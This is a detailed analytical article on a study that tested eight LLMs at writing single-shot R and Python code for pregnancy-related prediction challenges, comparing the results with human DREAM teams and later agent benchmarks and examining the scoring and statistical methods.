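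| Early preterm | KBJ | Blend of five classifiers of other types | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The last column comes from a check on whether the models had relied on timing instead of biology. The scores fell only a little, and Wisconsin's did not fall at all, so most of the predictive power came from inputs other than timing. All four models still used race, and Golob and colleagues do not report a similar check for race. The Techtmann Lab found that race was among its model's most important inputs.

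Golob and colleagues also tested which bacterial tables the better models used, by shuffling one table at a time and seeing whether the predictions changed. All eight good models for early preterm birth used phylotypes, seven used diversity measures and seven used community types. Only three used the tables of named species, genera and families. Any change in the predictions counted as use, so the test doesn't measure how much each table helped. One team's model used only one bacterial table, the phylotypes at a distance of 0.5, and predicted about as well as models that used many more. This is relevant to the later test of LLMs, which used a simplified version of the data.

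### How good the predictions were

The winning AUROC of 0.69 for preterm birth is modest. The median team did much worse, with an AUROC that Sarwal and colleagues give as 0.58 on both tasks, not far above guessing. An LLM that matches the median team here has shown very little ability to predict preterm birth. *Interpretable deep neural network identifies robust biomarkers for diseases* (2026), which reuses the challenge data to test a newer method, still describes the task as "particularly challenging".

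The top teams did far better at predicting early preterm birth, and several independent teams showed the same pattern. Golob and colleagues suggest that infection by bacteria rising from the vagina may cause a larger share of very early births. If so, the vaginal sample contains more of the evidence relevant to those births.

A model can have a high AUROC and still make useless predictions. In the check that left out the week of sampling, the Techtmann Lab's model kept an AUROC of 0.84 but flagged no one as likely to deliver early. Its scores ranked the women well, but all fell below the cut-off for predicting early delivery. The model was still right about 91% of the women, because about 91% did not deliver early. UCSF is therefore mistaken to describe the winning AUROC as "up to 87% accuracy", a figure that a program could beat by predicting "not early" for everyone.

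With the week of sampling included, KBJ's model identified 10 of the 13 early preterm births (77%) and wrongly flagged 21% of the other women. Because there were many more women in the second group, about three out of four positive predictions were wrong.

After the challenge, the organisers averaged predictions from several teams' models, which helps when the models make different mistakes. They tried three combinations: the top two models, all the models statistically close to the winner, and every team's best model. The second combination did best, with an AUROC of 0.74 for preterm birth and 0.91 for early preterm birth. Both figures are probably a little too high, because the organisers used the same test women to decide which models were close to the winner and to score the combination. Golob and colleagues call the models "shovel ready" for use in clinical trials, but also say the models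 need testing on new patients with a more regular sampling schedule.

### Conflicting figures

The published accounts are inconsistent on several basic numbers. Golob and colleagues write of 318 "teams" in their abstract and 318 "participants" in their results. UCSF says that over 300 teams submitted models, but there were too few submissions for that to be true. The paper lists 148 submissions for preterm birth and 121 for early preterm birth in the abstract, but 136 and 110 in the results. Even the larger counts total only 269, less than one per team. At five submissions per team, as few as 28 teams could have made the 136 submissions for preterm birth. The paper also gives the number of women in the test set as 148 in most places but 152 when describing some statistical checks.

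The discrepancy that matters most for the comparison with LLMs is in the winning scores. Golob and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.69 for preterm birth and 0.87 for early preterm birth. Sarwal and colleagues, citing the same challenge, give the top team 0.68 and 0.92. Rounding can't account for this, since the original scores to three decimals are 0.688 and 0.868. The 0.92 is even higher than the best combined model's 0.91 for early preterm birth. The main text of the 2026 paper does not explain the difference.

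The test set changed between the two papers. In 2025 Golob and colleagues published a correction stating that 12 women had been in both the training and the test data. The samples were different, but the organisers of the blood challenge avoided this kind of overlap by keeping each woman's samples together. The researchers removed the 12 women from one of the two test collections. The correction's abstract gives no recalculated scores, so it is unconfirmed whether this change produced the new figures.

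The discrepancy makes little difference for preterm birth, but for early preterm birth it widens the top team's lead over the median team from 0.29 to 0.34. Sarwal and colleagues used the higher figure as the human benchmark for the LLMs.

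## How the language models were prompted and their code run

For every request, Sarwal and colleagues wrote a prompt and sent it once to a model at its default settings. They saved the code from the reply, ran it on a shared computer and kept all the output, including error messages.

### The eight models

The researchers used four of the models online, on the providers' computers, and ran the other four on a machine of their own.

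| Model | Developer | Where it ran | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | OpenAI | Online | Reasoning model |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Online | General chat model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Online | Reasoning model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Online | Experimental reasoning model |
| DeepSeek distillation | DeepSeek | Locally | Small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers |
| Llama | Meta | Locally | Downloadable model |
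| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Locally | Small downloadable model |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Locally | Downloadable model |

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it gives its final answer. The "high" in o3-mini-high refers to the setting that lets o3-mini reason the longest.

The local models ran in LM Studio, a program for using downloaded LLMs, on a Windows 11 computer with 192 GB of memory and 24 processor cores. The paper calls these models "smaller" in its main text and lists their exact versions in a supplementary table, but the machine's memory limits how large they can have been. An LLM consists mostly of learned numbers, called parameters, which normally have to fit in memory. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 GB even at half a byte each, a common level of compression. Phi-4 has 14 billion and needs about 7 GB at the same compression.

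DeepSeek's distillations do fit on such machines. DeepSeek made them by training existing Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. One of the four local models was therefore a retrained Llama or Qwen, so the four were less varied than you would expect from their names.

None of the local models completed a task, which Sarwal and colleagues see as a sign of the advantages of larger, cloud-hosted models. The difference was probably due to size, because a model should write equally good code wherever it runs.

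They also suggest that local models may suit researchers who need to keep data private. But the prompts described the data and gave its location, so the LLM didn't need to receive any patient's measurements. A hospital could get code from an online model in this way and run it on its own computers, which makes privacy a weaker reason to choose a local model here.

### What the prompts asked for

Each prompt specified:

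- the type of data and where to find it, which for the blood gene-expression task was GEO;
- the number of measurements per sample;
- the outcome to predict;
- the division into training and test sets;
- the accuracy measure to calculate, RMSE or AUROC;
- a plot of the results.

For the placental methylation task, the prompt was roughly a request for a program that reads about 360,000 methylation values per placenta, fits a model of gestational age on the training placentas, applies it to the test placentas, reports the RMSE, and plots predicted against true ages.

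The LLM had to work out how to match each placenta's methylation values to its gestational age, arrange the table in the form that the modelling software expects, choose a type of model and set its options. GPT-4o's Python program, the most accurate on this task, used ridge regression on the methylation values alone. Standard software can fit a ridge regression in a line or two of code, so most of a program like this loads and arranges data.

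The models usually took between a few seconds and two minutes to reply. They wrote about a page of code per task, often with a comment before each block explaining what it did.

The LLMs had to write all this code without opening the files. A human programmer would normally look at the first few rows of a table before writing code to process it, but an LLM could not check whether it had guessed the column names correctly. This was a particular risk in the blood task, because the program had to download the samples from GEO and then extract the gestational ages from the accompanying records.

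The wording of a prompt can also affect the result. According to Gadye, the team phrased the prompts carefully to guide the LLMs to analyse the data as the DREAM teams had. Sarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they asked for models "in very specific ways", and they expect LLMs to do worse on more complex workflows.

### Default settings

The researchers left two settings, temperature and seed, at their defaults. Both affect how much an LLM's replies vary.

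An LLM writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The seed is the number used to start the random draws, so fixing it makes them repeatable in principle.

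Suppose an LLM is choosing between two software packages, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the first package 73% of the time. At 0.5, this rises to 88%, and near zero it almost always picks the first. This choice can determine much of the rest of the program, including whether it works.

The researchers used the models' default settings, which suits a test of ordinary use because most people never change them. With those settings, each program in the study was a random draw from the many that the model might have written. Anyone can rerun the saved code, but repeating a prompt may produce different code. When the researchers repeated their prompts to o3-mini-high, the new programs sometimes used a different type of predictive model.

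### Running the code

Sarwal and colleagues allowed only two kinds of edits to the models' code and did not correct even small errors. They disabled any line for installing a package (a library of ready-made code), and they added lines to the successful programs to save each individual prediction.

For the first edit, the researchers installed all the packages that any of the LLMs' programs needed before running any of them. This kept conditions the same for every program, because a newly installed package can change how later programs behave. It also removed a common source of trouble, since a beginner who copied the same code onto a new laptop might have had to install missing packages first.

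The second edit, which the paper describes as purely aesthetic, saved the predictions for drawing the figures. They were also useful for the statistical tests comparing the best LLM with the top human team, because those tests needed both sides' predictions for each sample.

All the programs ran on one Linux computer with 56 logical processors and 250 GiB of memory, using R 4.4.2 or Python 3.11. The placental task would strain a much smaller machine because the training data alone take up about 5 GB (360,000 measurements × 1,742 placentas × 8 bytes), and a program often makes several copies of a table while rearranging it. The code for this task took a few hours to run.

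Each program also calculated its own test score, so it had to read the true outcomes for the test set, which the DREAM organisers had hidden from the human teams. A badly written program could have let those outcomes influence the model, for example by using all the samples to pick the most predictive genes before separating the training and test sets. This would have inflated the score. Sarwal and colleagues report that none of the four successful LLMs wrote code that leaked information in this way.

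The researchers published the code, the figures it produced and everything R and Python printed while running it, including errors. The main collection has 48 code files, one for each combination of eight models, three challenges and two languages. The preterm and early preterm birth tasks were part of one challenge, so they shared a file, but the study scored them separately. In each language, every model either completed both tasks or failed both. The study's 64 results therefore come from 48 files, and the two from a shared file are probably not independent.

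### "No human input"

Gadye's phrase "no human input" is true only in the sense that nobody helped the LLMs once they had the prompt.

People had done a great deal of work before the LLMs' code ran. The DREAM organisers had chosen questions that the data could answer and converted the bacterial sequences from nine studies into comparable measurements. Sarwal and colleagues gave the LLMs datasets with no missing values. They also simplified the two tasks on vaginal bacteria so that the programs did not have to handle several samples from the same woman. They then wrote the prompts, and installed the packages before running the code.

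The study tests whether an LLM can write a prediction program for data that experts have already prepared and described. Preparing and describing the data can take longer than writing the model.

### What a single attempt measures

Single-shot prompting measures how often a model's first answer works. It makes the comparison between LLMs fair and easy to repeat, because no model benefits from a more skilful or patient user. It also suits a study partly about beginners, who may not be able to repair faulty code.

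A single attempt at each program is an imprecise measure, though. If a local model had a 30% chance of writing a working program each time, it would still fail at all six programs (three challenges in two languages) about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the work at all. With three independent attempts at each program, the same model would have produced a working one about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Sarwal and colleagues accept that the local models might have succeeded with more runs or other settings.

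Single-shot prompting also differs from how people normally use a chatbot to write code. When a program fails, a user can paste in the error message and ask for a correction, even without understanding the error. In July 2025 the preprint *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges* reported a classroom experiment closer to this kind of use, in which graduate students used LLMs to enter biomedical competitions on the website Kaggle. Their scores were often close to those of the leading human participants, though they did not top the rankings.

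An agent automates the exchange by connecting an LLM to software that runs its code and returns the output, so that the LLM can read an error message, rewrite the program and try again. It can also inspect the data first and compare several models. An agent can often fix failures like many of those in the study, such as a request for a column that didn't exist. Sarwal and colleagues call for future work on agents, and warn that this work will need secure access to data and careful management of computing resources.

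### Tests of newer models and agents

The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025, a year before the paper appeared.

*Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery* (Gaudio, Bliss and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test on molecular data. Cell-free RNA circulates in blood plasma outside cells, and the mix of RNA can show which tissues are damaged or inflamed. The researchers uploaded a table of gene readings and diagnoses for 70% of the patients and told the LLM to build a classifier. They then uploaded readings for the other 30% without diagnoses and asked the LLM to predict each patient's diagnosis. The LLMs worked with the data directly instead of writing code for someone else to run.

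The researchers ran each LLM 50 times with a prompt that named the diseases and 50 times with one that hid them, dividing the patients differently each time. For comparison, they ran a standard procedure that selects genes statistically and fits a lasso, a form of penalised regression. The table gives the average accuracy for OpenAI's o3, the most successful LLM. The accuracy of always guessing the more common diagnosis can be calculated from the group sizes.

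| Groups to tell apart | Always guessing the larger group | Standard procedure | o3, diseases hidden | o3, diseases named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki disease and a similar syndrome after COVID-19, in children | 70% | 86.7% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| Tuberculosis and other respiratory illness | 57% | 82.6% | 77.6% | 76.3% |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome and inactive healthy people | 55% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 55.0% |

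In the first comparison, o3 did not differ significantly from the standard procedure, and in the second it was clearly worse. In the third, the two performed about the same, but only because neither did much better than guessing. Naming the diseases did not improve accuracy, so o3's results probably depended more on its programming skill than on its medical knowledge.

The other LLMs did worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 averaged about 50% on tuberculosis, below the score for always guessing the larger group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled or crashed so often that the researchers dropped it from this part of the study.

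Medical knowledge helped more in a separate experiment, where Gaudio and colleagues asked six LLMs to choose useful genes from a list and then fitted the classifiers themselves. For tuberculosis, which has a large published literature, the LLMs' choices worked about as well as genes selected statistically from the data. GPT-4o, which Sarwal and colleagues also tested, often named items that were not on the list. OpenAI's newer o3 followed the instructions better. The Gaudio study appeared in June 2026, but its newest models date from the first half of 2025.

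*Agentomics* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026) compared single-shot prompting with an agent, also called Agentomics, built on the same LLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The agent has no access to the test set. It explores the data, sets aside part of the training set for validation, then writes and tests a model. Software checks the output of each step and sends errors back to the LLM for correction. The agent then uses its earlier results to plan another attempt, and continues for eight hours at an average cost of $9.40.

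The researchers used 20 datasets on proteins, drug molecules, and DNA and RNA sequences, for which human experts had already published models.

| Type of data | Runs that produced predictions: single reply | Agent | Share of human entries beaten: single reply | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 56% | 100% | 6% | 76% |
| Drug molecules | 48% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| DNA and RNA sequences | 80% | 100% | 22% | 60% |

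The shares of human entries beaten include only runs that produced predictions, so the agent built better models as well as avoiding crashes. Some of this improvement may come from its eight hours of computing and access to ready-made biological models, as well as the feedback. The researchers also report that the agent beat the best human model on 11 of the 20 datasets, counting the best of three runs on each, but only 19 of the 60 individual runs set a new record.

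Newer LLMs make single-shot prompting more reliable, but an agent still helps. In *BioDyad*, Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues (2026) ran three 2026 models on 76 biomedical prediction tasks. On the first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid predictions for 52 tasks, GLM-5.1 for 21 and DeepSeek-V4 for 14. With the researchers' agent and two hours per task, all three models completed nearly every task. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, with failures counted as zero. Its first-attempt average was about 0.69 on the tasks where that attempt worked (0.472 / (52/76)), so most of the gap between the two scores seems to have come from code that failed outright, though those tasks may also have been easier than the rest.

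*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that reached, on average, the 74th percentile of public human rankings across 24 biomedical tasks.

Agents are less dependable when an analysis requires scientific judgement. *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on short problems using data about how cells control their genes, including DNA methylation. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, passed 45% of its attempts. Agents often found the right files and calculated useful intermediate results, but failed at decisions that depended on understanding the laboratory method.

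In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) found a similar weakness in longer work. They turned published studies into 97 tasks, two-thirds of them involving gene-activity data, and tested 12 models as agents. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest, averaging 0.57 out of 1. Its score rose to 0.67 when the researchers told it which answers were wrong and let it retry. The most common mistake was reporting far too many or too few results, for example by applying a different statistical filter from the one requested.

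The retries in OmicsBench relied on an answer key, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have. An agent building a prediction model can get similar feedback by holding back part of its training set, as Agentomics does. This makes the four pregnancy tasks better suited to agents than many other kinds of biological analysis.

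## How working code was scored

Sarwal and colleagues ranked the eight LLMs by giving each one up to five points per task in each language. With four tasks and two languages, the maximum total was 40.

| Points | What the program had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Load the data, find the relevant variables and match each sample's measurements to its record |
| 2 | Fit a model to the training set, apply it to the test set and calculate the RMSE or AUROC |
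| 1 | Draw the requested plot |
| 1 | Come close to the most accurate LLM on that task, within 0.02 for AUROC or 0.1 week for RMSE |

Two authors with expertise in R and Python reviewed the output printed as each program ran and assigned the points. Most of the scoring needed little judgement, since they could see whether a program had printed a test score.

OpenAI's o3-mini-high came first with 33 points, 20 in R and 13 in Python. In R, it earned the full 5 points on each of the four tasks. In Python, it scored 5 on the preterm task and 4 on both the placental and early preterm tasks, losing a point on each of those two for a missing plot. Its Python program for the blood task failed and scored 0.

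| Model | Tasks completed, of 8 | Plots drawn | Accuracy points | Python total | R total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 7 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Each of the four local models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### No partial credit in practice

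Under these rules, a program that prepared the data correctly and then crashed should have earned one point, but every program in the published table got either zero or at least the three points for data and modelling. An LLM's total score is therefore three times the number of tasks it completed, plus its points for plots and accuracy.

This is odd because Sarwal and colleagues list errors in model-fitting commands among the causes of failure, and a program that reached that step had normally already loaded and matched its data. The reviewers apparently gave zero to any program that stopped before producing a test score.

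A program with one wrong word near the end gets the same score as a program that never found the data. The difference would matter to a user, since the first program might take only a minute to fix.

In the DREAM test, an LLM that failed at the first step could not be tested on the next. Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* by breaking the analyses in 39 published studies into 293 coding tasks, each covering one step. When a step depended on earlier ones, they supplied correct code for those, so an LLM that struggled to merge two tables could still be tested on analysing the merged table.

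### What the accuracy point rewards

The accuracy point was based on how the LLMs scored against one another, not on the human scores. On the preterm birth task, the best LLM-written program had an AUROC of 0.57, so a program needed only about 0.55 to earn the point, compared with 0.5 for guessing. All 12 completed runs on the two vaginal bacteria tasks earned the point.

GPT-4o's Python program for the placental task and o3-mini-high's R program for preterm birth both got five points, though the first beat the top human team and the second could hardly predict the outcome. The scoring also gave accuracy no more weight than drawing a plot.

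The ranking therefore mostly measures how reliably each LLM wrote code that ran, though it is easy to misread as a ranking of predictive skill. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* names o3-mini as the best performer and credits it with beating the human teams on the placental task. But GPT-4o wrote the most accurate program for that task, and the study's paper names only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as having beaten the top team. Gadye makes a similar mistake in the UCSF press release, writing that four of the eight tools produced models that performed as well as the DREAM teams', when four is the number of LLMs whose code completed at least one task.

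### Inconsistencies in the published scores

Sarwal and colleagues write that in three cases an LLM's R code made predictions but failed to plot them. Their table shows five missing plots, three in Python and two in R. In Python, o3-mini-high's plots are missing for the placental and early preterm tasks, and Gemini's is missing for the preterm task. In R, DeepSeek-R1's plots are missing for the two vaginal bacteria tasks. The published totals match the table, so the statement about R code is probably wrong, and Sarwal and colleagues may have meant the three Python cases.

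In another mismatch, the table gives DeepSeek-R1 the accuracy point for the blood task in R but does not give it to GPT-4o. According to a figure caption, however, the two models' programs made identical predictions on this task, and the discussion section reports the same RMSE of 5.4 weeks for three LLMs. Only three LLMs completed the blood task, so GPT-4o should probably have received the point, for a total of 24.

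The researchers also define the accuracy point in two ways. The methods section gives the margins of 0.02 and 0.1 week, while the note under the table defines it as a result "within one significant digit" of the best. The difference may have mattered for o3-mini-high's Python program on the placental task, which received the point. The paper implies that this program did not beat the top human team's 1.24 weeks. If so, it was at least 0.12 weeks behind GPT-4o's 1.12, which is outside the 0.1-week margin.

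None of these corrections would erase o3-mini-high's ten-point lead, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are one point apart, too close to treat their order as meaningful.

### Completion rates

The paper's abstract gives the completion rates as 14 out of 16 in R and 7 out of 16 in Python. Each denominator is four tasks multiplied by four LLMs, because the researchers counted only the LLMs that completed at least one task. Excluding the LLMs that failed every task raises the rates.

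| Language | The four LLMs that completed a task | All eight LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| R | 14 of 16 (88%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |
| Python | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 32 (22%) |
| Both | 21 of 32 (66%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |

The smaller denominators are useful to a reader who already knows which LLMs work and wants to choose a language. A beginner who picked one of the eight LLMs without knowing which ones worked had about a one in three chance of getting a working program.

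The four local models account for half of the 64 runs and all of the difference between the two columns. Live Science lists them as Qwen 2.5 Coder, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and a DeepSeek distillation based on Qwen. Qwen 2.5 Coder is specialised for programming, so a lack of training in code is unlikely to explain its score of zero.

### R against Python

R did twice as well as Python whichever denominator is used. In the July 2025 preprint, Sarwal and colleagues attributed this to Bioconductor, a large collection of R packages for biological data, including tools for fetching data from GEO. Counting the completed tasks shows that this explains less than half of the gap.

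| Task | Completed in R, of 4 LLMs | Completed in Python, of 4 LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Blood gene-expression (Q1) | 3 | 0 |
| Placental methylation (Q2) | 3 | 3 |
| Preterm birth (Q3A) | 4 | 2 |
| Early preterm birth (Q3B) | 4 | 2 |

The models completed seven more tasks in R than in Python. Three of the seven came from the blood task, the only one that required a download from GEO. The other four came from the two vaginal bacteria tasks, which shared a file, so two faulty Python files, one by GPT-4o and one by DeepSeek-R1, explain all four. The two languages tied on the placental task, which had the largest dataset.

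The evidence for a general advantage of R is therefore weaker than it appears from the count of 14 against 7. When files are counted instead of tasks, an LLM's R file worked and its Python file for the same challenge failed in five cases, and the reverse never happened. If the languages were equally good, all five cases would favour the same language about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Three of the five also involve the same obstacle, the GEO download, so those three are not really separate evidence.

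Wang and colleagues tested LLMs on tasks in both Python and R and let them correct their code over five rounds. The LLMs then solved roughly 60–80% of the easy tasks in Python and 40–70% in R. On hard tasks they did better in R, solving 50–60%, compared with 20–25% in Python. These figures are only loosely comparable because the researchers defined difficulty separately for each language. Correct solutions tended to be simpler in R because its specialised medical packages handle more of the analysis.

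### Why no Python program completed the blood task

All the Python programs for the blood task failed either to retrieve the gene readings from GEO or to extract information from the accompanying records.

Sarwal and colleagues point out that the manuals for Bioconductor's packages contain worked examples of how to load and read GEO data. An LLM trained on those manuals could reproduce code that people had already tested. The LLMs seem to have had less of this code to copy in Python.

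*GenoTEX* (2024), a benchmark for automated analysis of gene-expression data, reports the same obstacle. None of the existing methods it tested wrote working code for preparing GEO datasets, however detailed the instructions. The files follow special formats, and the methods could not adjust to unexpected data. In one example, the code turned every patient's value for the trait under study into a missing value. The researchers had to correct the loading code by hand before they could test the later steps.

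None of the programs in the blood task got as far as modeling gene activity, so their failures give little evidence of whether the LLMs could do it in Python.

### Other causes of failure

Across all the tasks, Sarwal and colleagues report these kinds of error:

- loading a package that does not exist;
- failing to download the GEO data or read its sample records, in Python;
- selecting a variable that was not in the data;
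- failing to join the measurements to the sample records before fitting a model;
- calling a function for fitting or plotting incorrectly.

The paper does not count how often each one occurred, though anyone could do so from the published error messages.

Installing every required package in advance could not help a program that tried to load one that did not exist. Models of that period commonly invented package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) cites an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models in 2024 did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. This may partly explain why all four local models failed.

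Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 on five newer models and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The only open-weight model among them, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the rest. Between 4% and 6% of replies to Python questions included at least one invented package. Churilov did not test R.

Selecting missing variables and misusing packages were also common errors in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Given the error messages, the LLMs fixed many of these mistakes, mostly within two rounds. The share of tasks solved rose by about 20 percentage points on average after five rounds.

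The most common failure in Wang and colleagues' study was code that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. They could detect this because they had written a correct solution for every task. The UCSF–Wayne State study's five-point score is less likely to catch such errors. A program that matched women to the wrong birth outcomes would still fit a model, print an AUROC near 0.5 and draw a plot, so it would earn at least four points unless a reviewer noticed the mistake. On the preterm birth task, an AUROC of 0.55 was enough for the accuracy point, so the program could earn the fifth point with a little luck.

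There is no sign that the LLMs' programs scrambled the data. The programs from the three most accurate LLMs made identical predictions on both vaginal bacteria tasks, which would be unlikely if each had scrambled the data in its own way.

### The repeat runs

Sarwal and colleagues sent the same prompts to o3-mini-high three more times to see how much chance affected the results. It again completed seven of the eight tasks (87.5%), so its high completion rate was not due to chance.

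Accuracy varied more, because the new programs used different types of model or tuned them differently. The original result matched the average of the three repeats on five of the seven completed tasks, was better on one and was worse on another. The original scores are therefore a fair summary of what o3-mini-high typically achieves, though the averages can hide wide variation between repeats.

The researchers repeated the prompts only for the top-ranked LLM. A model that nearly always succeeds will give similar results each time, so chance affects LLMs in the middle of the ranking most.

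An LLM with a 50% chance of writing a working file for each of three challenges in each of two languages would produce two or fewer working files out of six about a third of the time, and four or more equally often. Gemini produced two, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 produced four each, a difference that luck alone could easily explain. Two more successes in R, on the blood and placental tasks, could have raised Gemini's score from 19 points to as many as 29 and put it in second place.

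The study's most striking result also comes from an LLM whose prompts the researchers did not repeat. GPT-4o wrote a ridge regression in Python that beat the top human team on the placental task, but its R program for the same task missed the accuracy point. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote a ridge regression in Python that beat the top team and an R program that missed the accuracy point. This is a partial check on GPT-4o's result, but how often either LLM would beat the top team again is unknown.

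## How prediction accuracy was scored against the human teams

Twenty-one of the study's 64 runs produced a test score. For each task, Sarwal and colleagues compared the best of these scores with those of the median and top human teams.

| Task | Measure | Best LLM | Median team | Top team | p value, best LLM against top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood gene-expression (Q1) | RMSE in weeks, lower is better | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 | < 0.001 |
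| Placental methylation (Q2) | RMSE in weeks, lower is better | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 | 0.02 |
| Preterm birth (Q3A) | AUROC, higher is better | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Early preterm birth (Q3B) | AUROC, higher is better | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.008 |

The p value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally accurate. The researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, the top team beat the best LLM on the blood and early preterm birth tasks, the best LLM beat the top team on the placental task, and the difference on the preterm birth task was not significant. The researchers did not test any LLM against the median team.

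The humans' two significant wins were large, while the LLM's one significant win was small. On the blood task, the best LLM's RMSE was 0.92 weeks (about six days) higher than the top team's. On the placental task, it was 0.12 weeks (less than a day) lower.

Neither measure in the table is accuracy as Live Science explains it for machine learning, the number of correct predictions divided by the total. For example, an AUROC of 0.57 does not mean that the program was right about 57% of the women.

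### Bootstrap intervals for the dating tasks

A test score depends partly on which patients happened to be in the test set. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of studies.

For the two dating tasks, Sarwal and colleagues used the bootstrap, which imitates testing a model on new groups of patients by drawing repeatedly from the one group available. On the placental test set, it works like this:

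1. Draw 384 placentas at random from the 384 in the test set, returning each one before drawing the next. Some placentas come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
2. Calculate the RMSE on the drawn placentas.
3. Repeat both steps until there are 1,000 RMSEs.
4. In the simplest version, discard the 25 lowest and the 25 highest. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

In the earlier RMSE example, a model missed three pregnancies by 1, −2 and 3 weeks, for an RMSE of 2.16. One draw might contain the first pregnancy twice and the third once, which gives an RMSE of 1.91. Another might contain the second once and the third twice, which gives 2.71. The RMSE varies much less between draws with 384 pregnancies than with three.

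The bootstrap keeps the fitted model fixed, so the interval leaves out the chance that the same prompt would have produced a different program.

The 368 samples in the blood test set probably came from only about 70 women. If the researchers drew samples individually instead of keeping each woman's samples together, their interval is too narrow, and they don't mention any allowance for this in their description of the method. Tarca and colleagues did allow for repeated samples when they tested whether the winning team's estimates rose with the true ages.

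The size of the problem depends on how similar the errors are for samples from the same woman. With k samples per woman and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the uncertainty grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For five samples per woman and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the correct interval would be about 50% wider than one that treats the samples as independent.

### Paired t-tests on absolute errors

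To compare the best LLM with the top team on the dating tasks, the researchers used paired t-tests. For each test sample, they took the size of each model's miss, ignoring its direction, and subtracted one from the other:

dᵢ = |top team's error on sample i| − |LLM's error on sample i|

The test then asks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be chance:

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average of the differences, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of samples. A value of t further from zero gives a smaller p value.

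Suppose the human model's errors on four placentas are 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 weeks, and those of the LLM's program are 0.8, 1.9, 0.5 and 1.2. The differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the paired t statistic is about 2.3. With four placentas, that gives a p value of about 0.10, but with 384 the same t would give about 0.02, the value in the study.

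Pairing makes the test more sensitive. Some placentas' gestational age is hard for any model to estimate, and subtracting one model's error from the other's on the same placenta removes much of this shared difficulty. In the example, the errors range from 0.5 to 2.0 weeks, but the differences range only from 0 to 0.3 weeks.

The p value of 0.02 is not strictly a test of the difference between the RMSEs of 1.12 and 1.24 in the table, because the test compares average misses, while RMSE squares each miss before averaging. The two measures can rank models differently. If one model misses each of four placentas by 1 week, and another dates three perfectly but misses the fourth by 3 weeks, the second has the smaller average miss (0.75 weeks against 1) but the larger RMSE (1.5 weeks against 1).

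The two measures probably agree on the placental task. *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies* reports that the top team's predictions were off by 0.99 weeks on average. If the LLM's errors had a similar distribution, its predictions were off by about 0.89 weeks on average, or about 0.7 days less. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the p value, is about 0.1 to 1.2 days.

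A rough test of the squared errors gives a similar answer. If the errors are normally distributed and the two models' errors are unrelated, RMSEs of 1.12 and 1.24 on 384 placentas would produce a p value just under 0.05. The p value would be lower if the models tended to make large errors on the same placentas, as models trained on the same data usually do. The researchers could have tested the RMSEs directly by scoring both models on each bootstrap draw and recording the difference.

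On the blood task, an ordinary paired t-test treats all 368 samples as independent, which overstates the evidence. The top team's win would probably still be statistically significant after correcting for this. A p value below 0.001 requires a t of at least 3.3, and dividing that by the factor of 1.5 from the earlier example gives 2.2, which corresponds to a p value of about 0.03.

### DeLong intervals and tests

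The AUROC for preterm birth is calculated from 5,280 pairs, each made up of one of the 60 preterm cases and one of the 88 non-cases in the original test set. Each of these 148 women appears in at least 60 pairs, so treating the pairs as independent would make the score look far more certain than it is.

The DeLong method, which the researchers used for both vaginal bacteria tasks, avoids this by giving each woman one number. For a case, the number is the share of non-cases with a lower risk score than hers. For a non-case, it is the share of cases with a higher risk score than hers. The average is the AUROC in both groups, and the spread within each group gives the uncertainty:

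variance of the AUROC ≈ S₁² / m + S₀² / n

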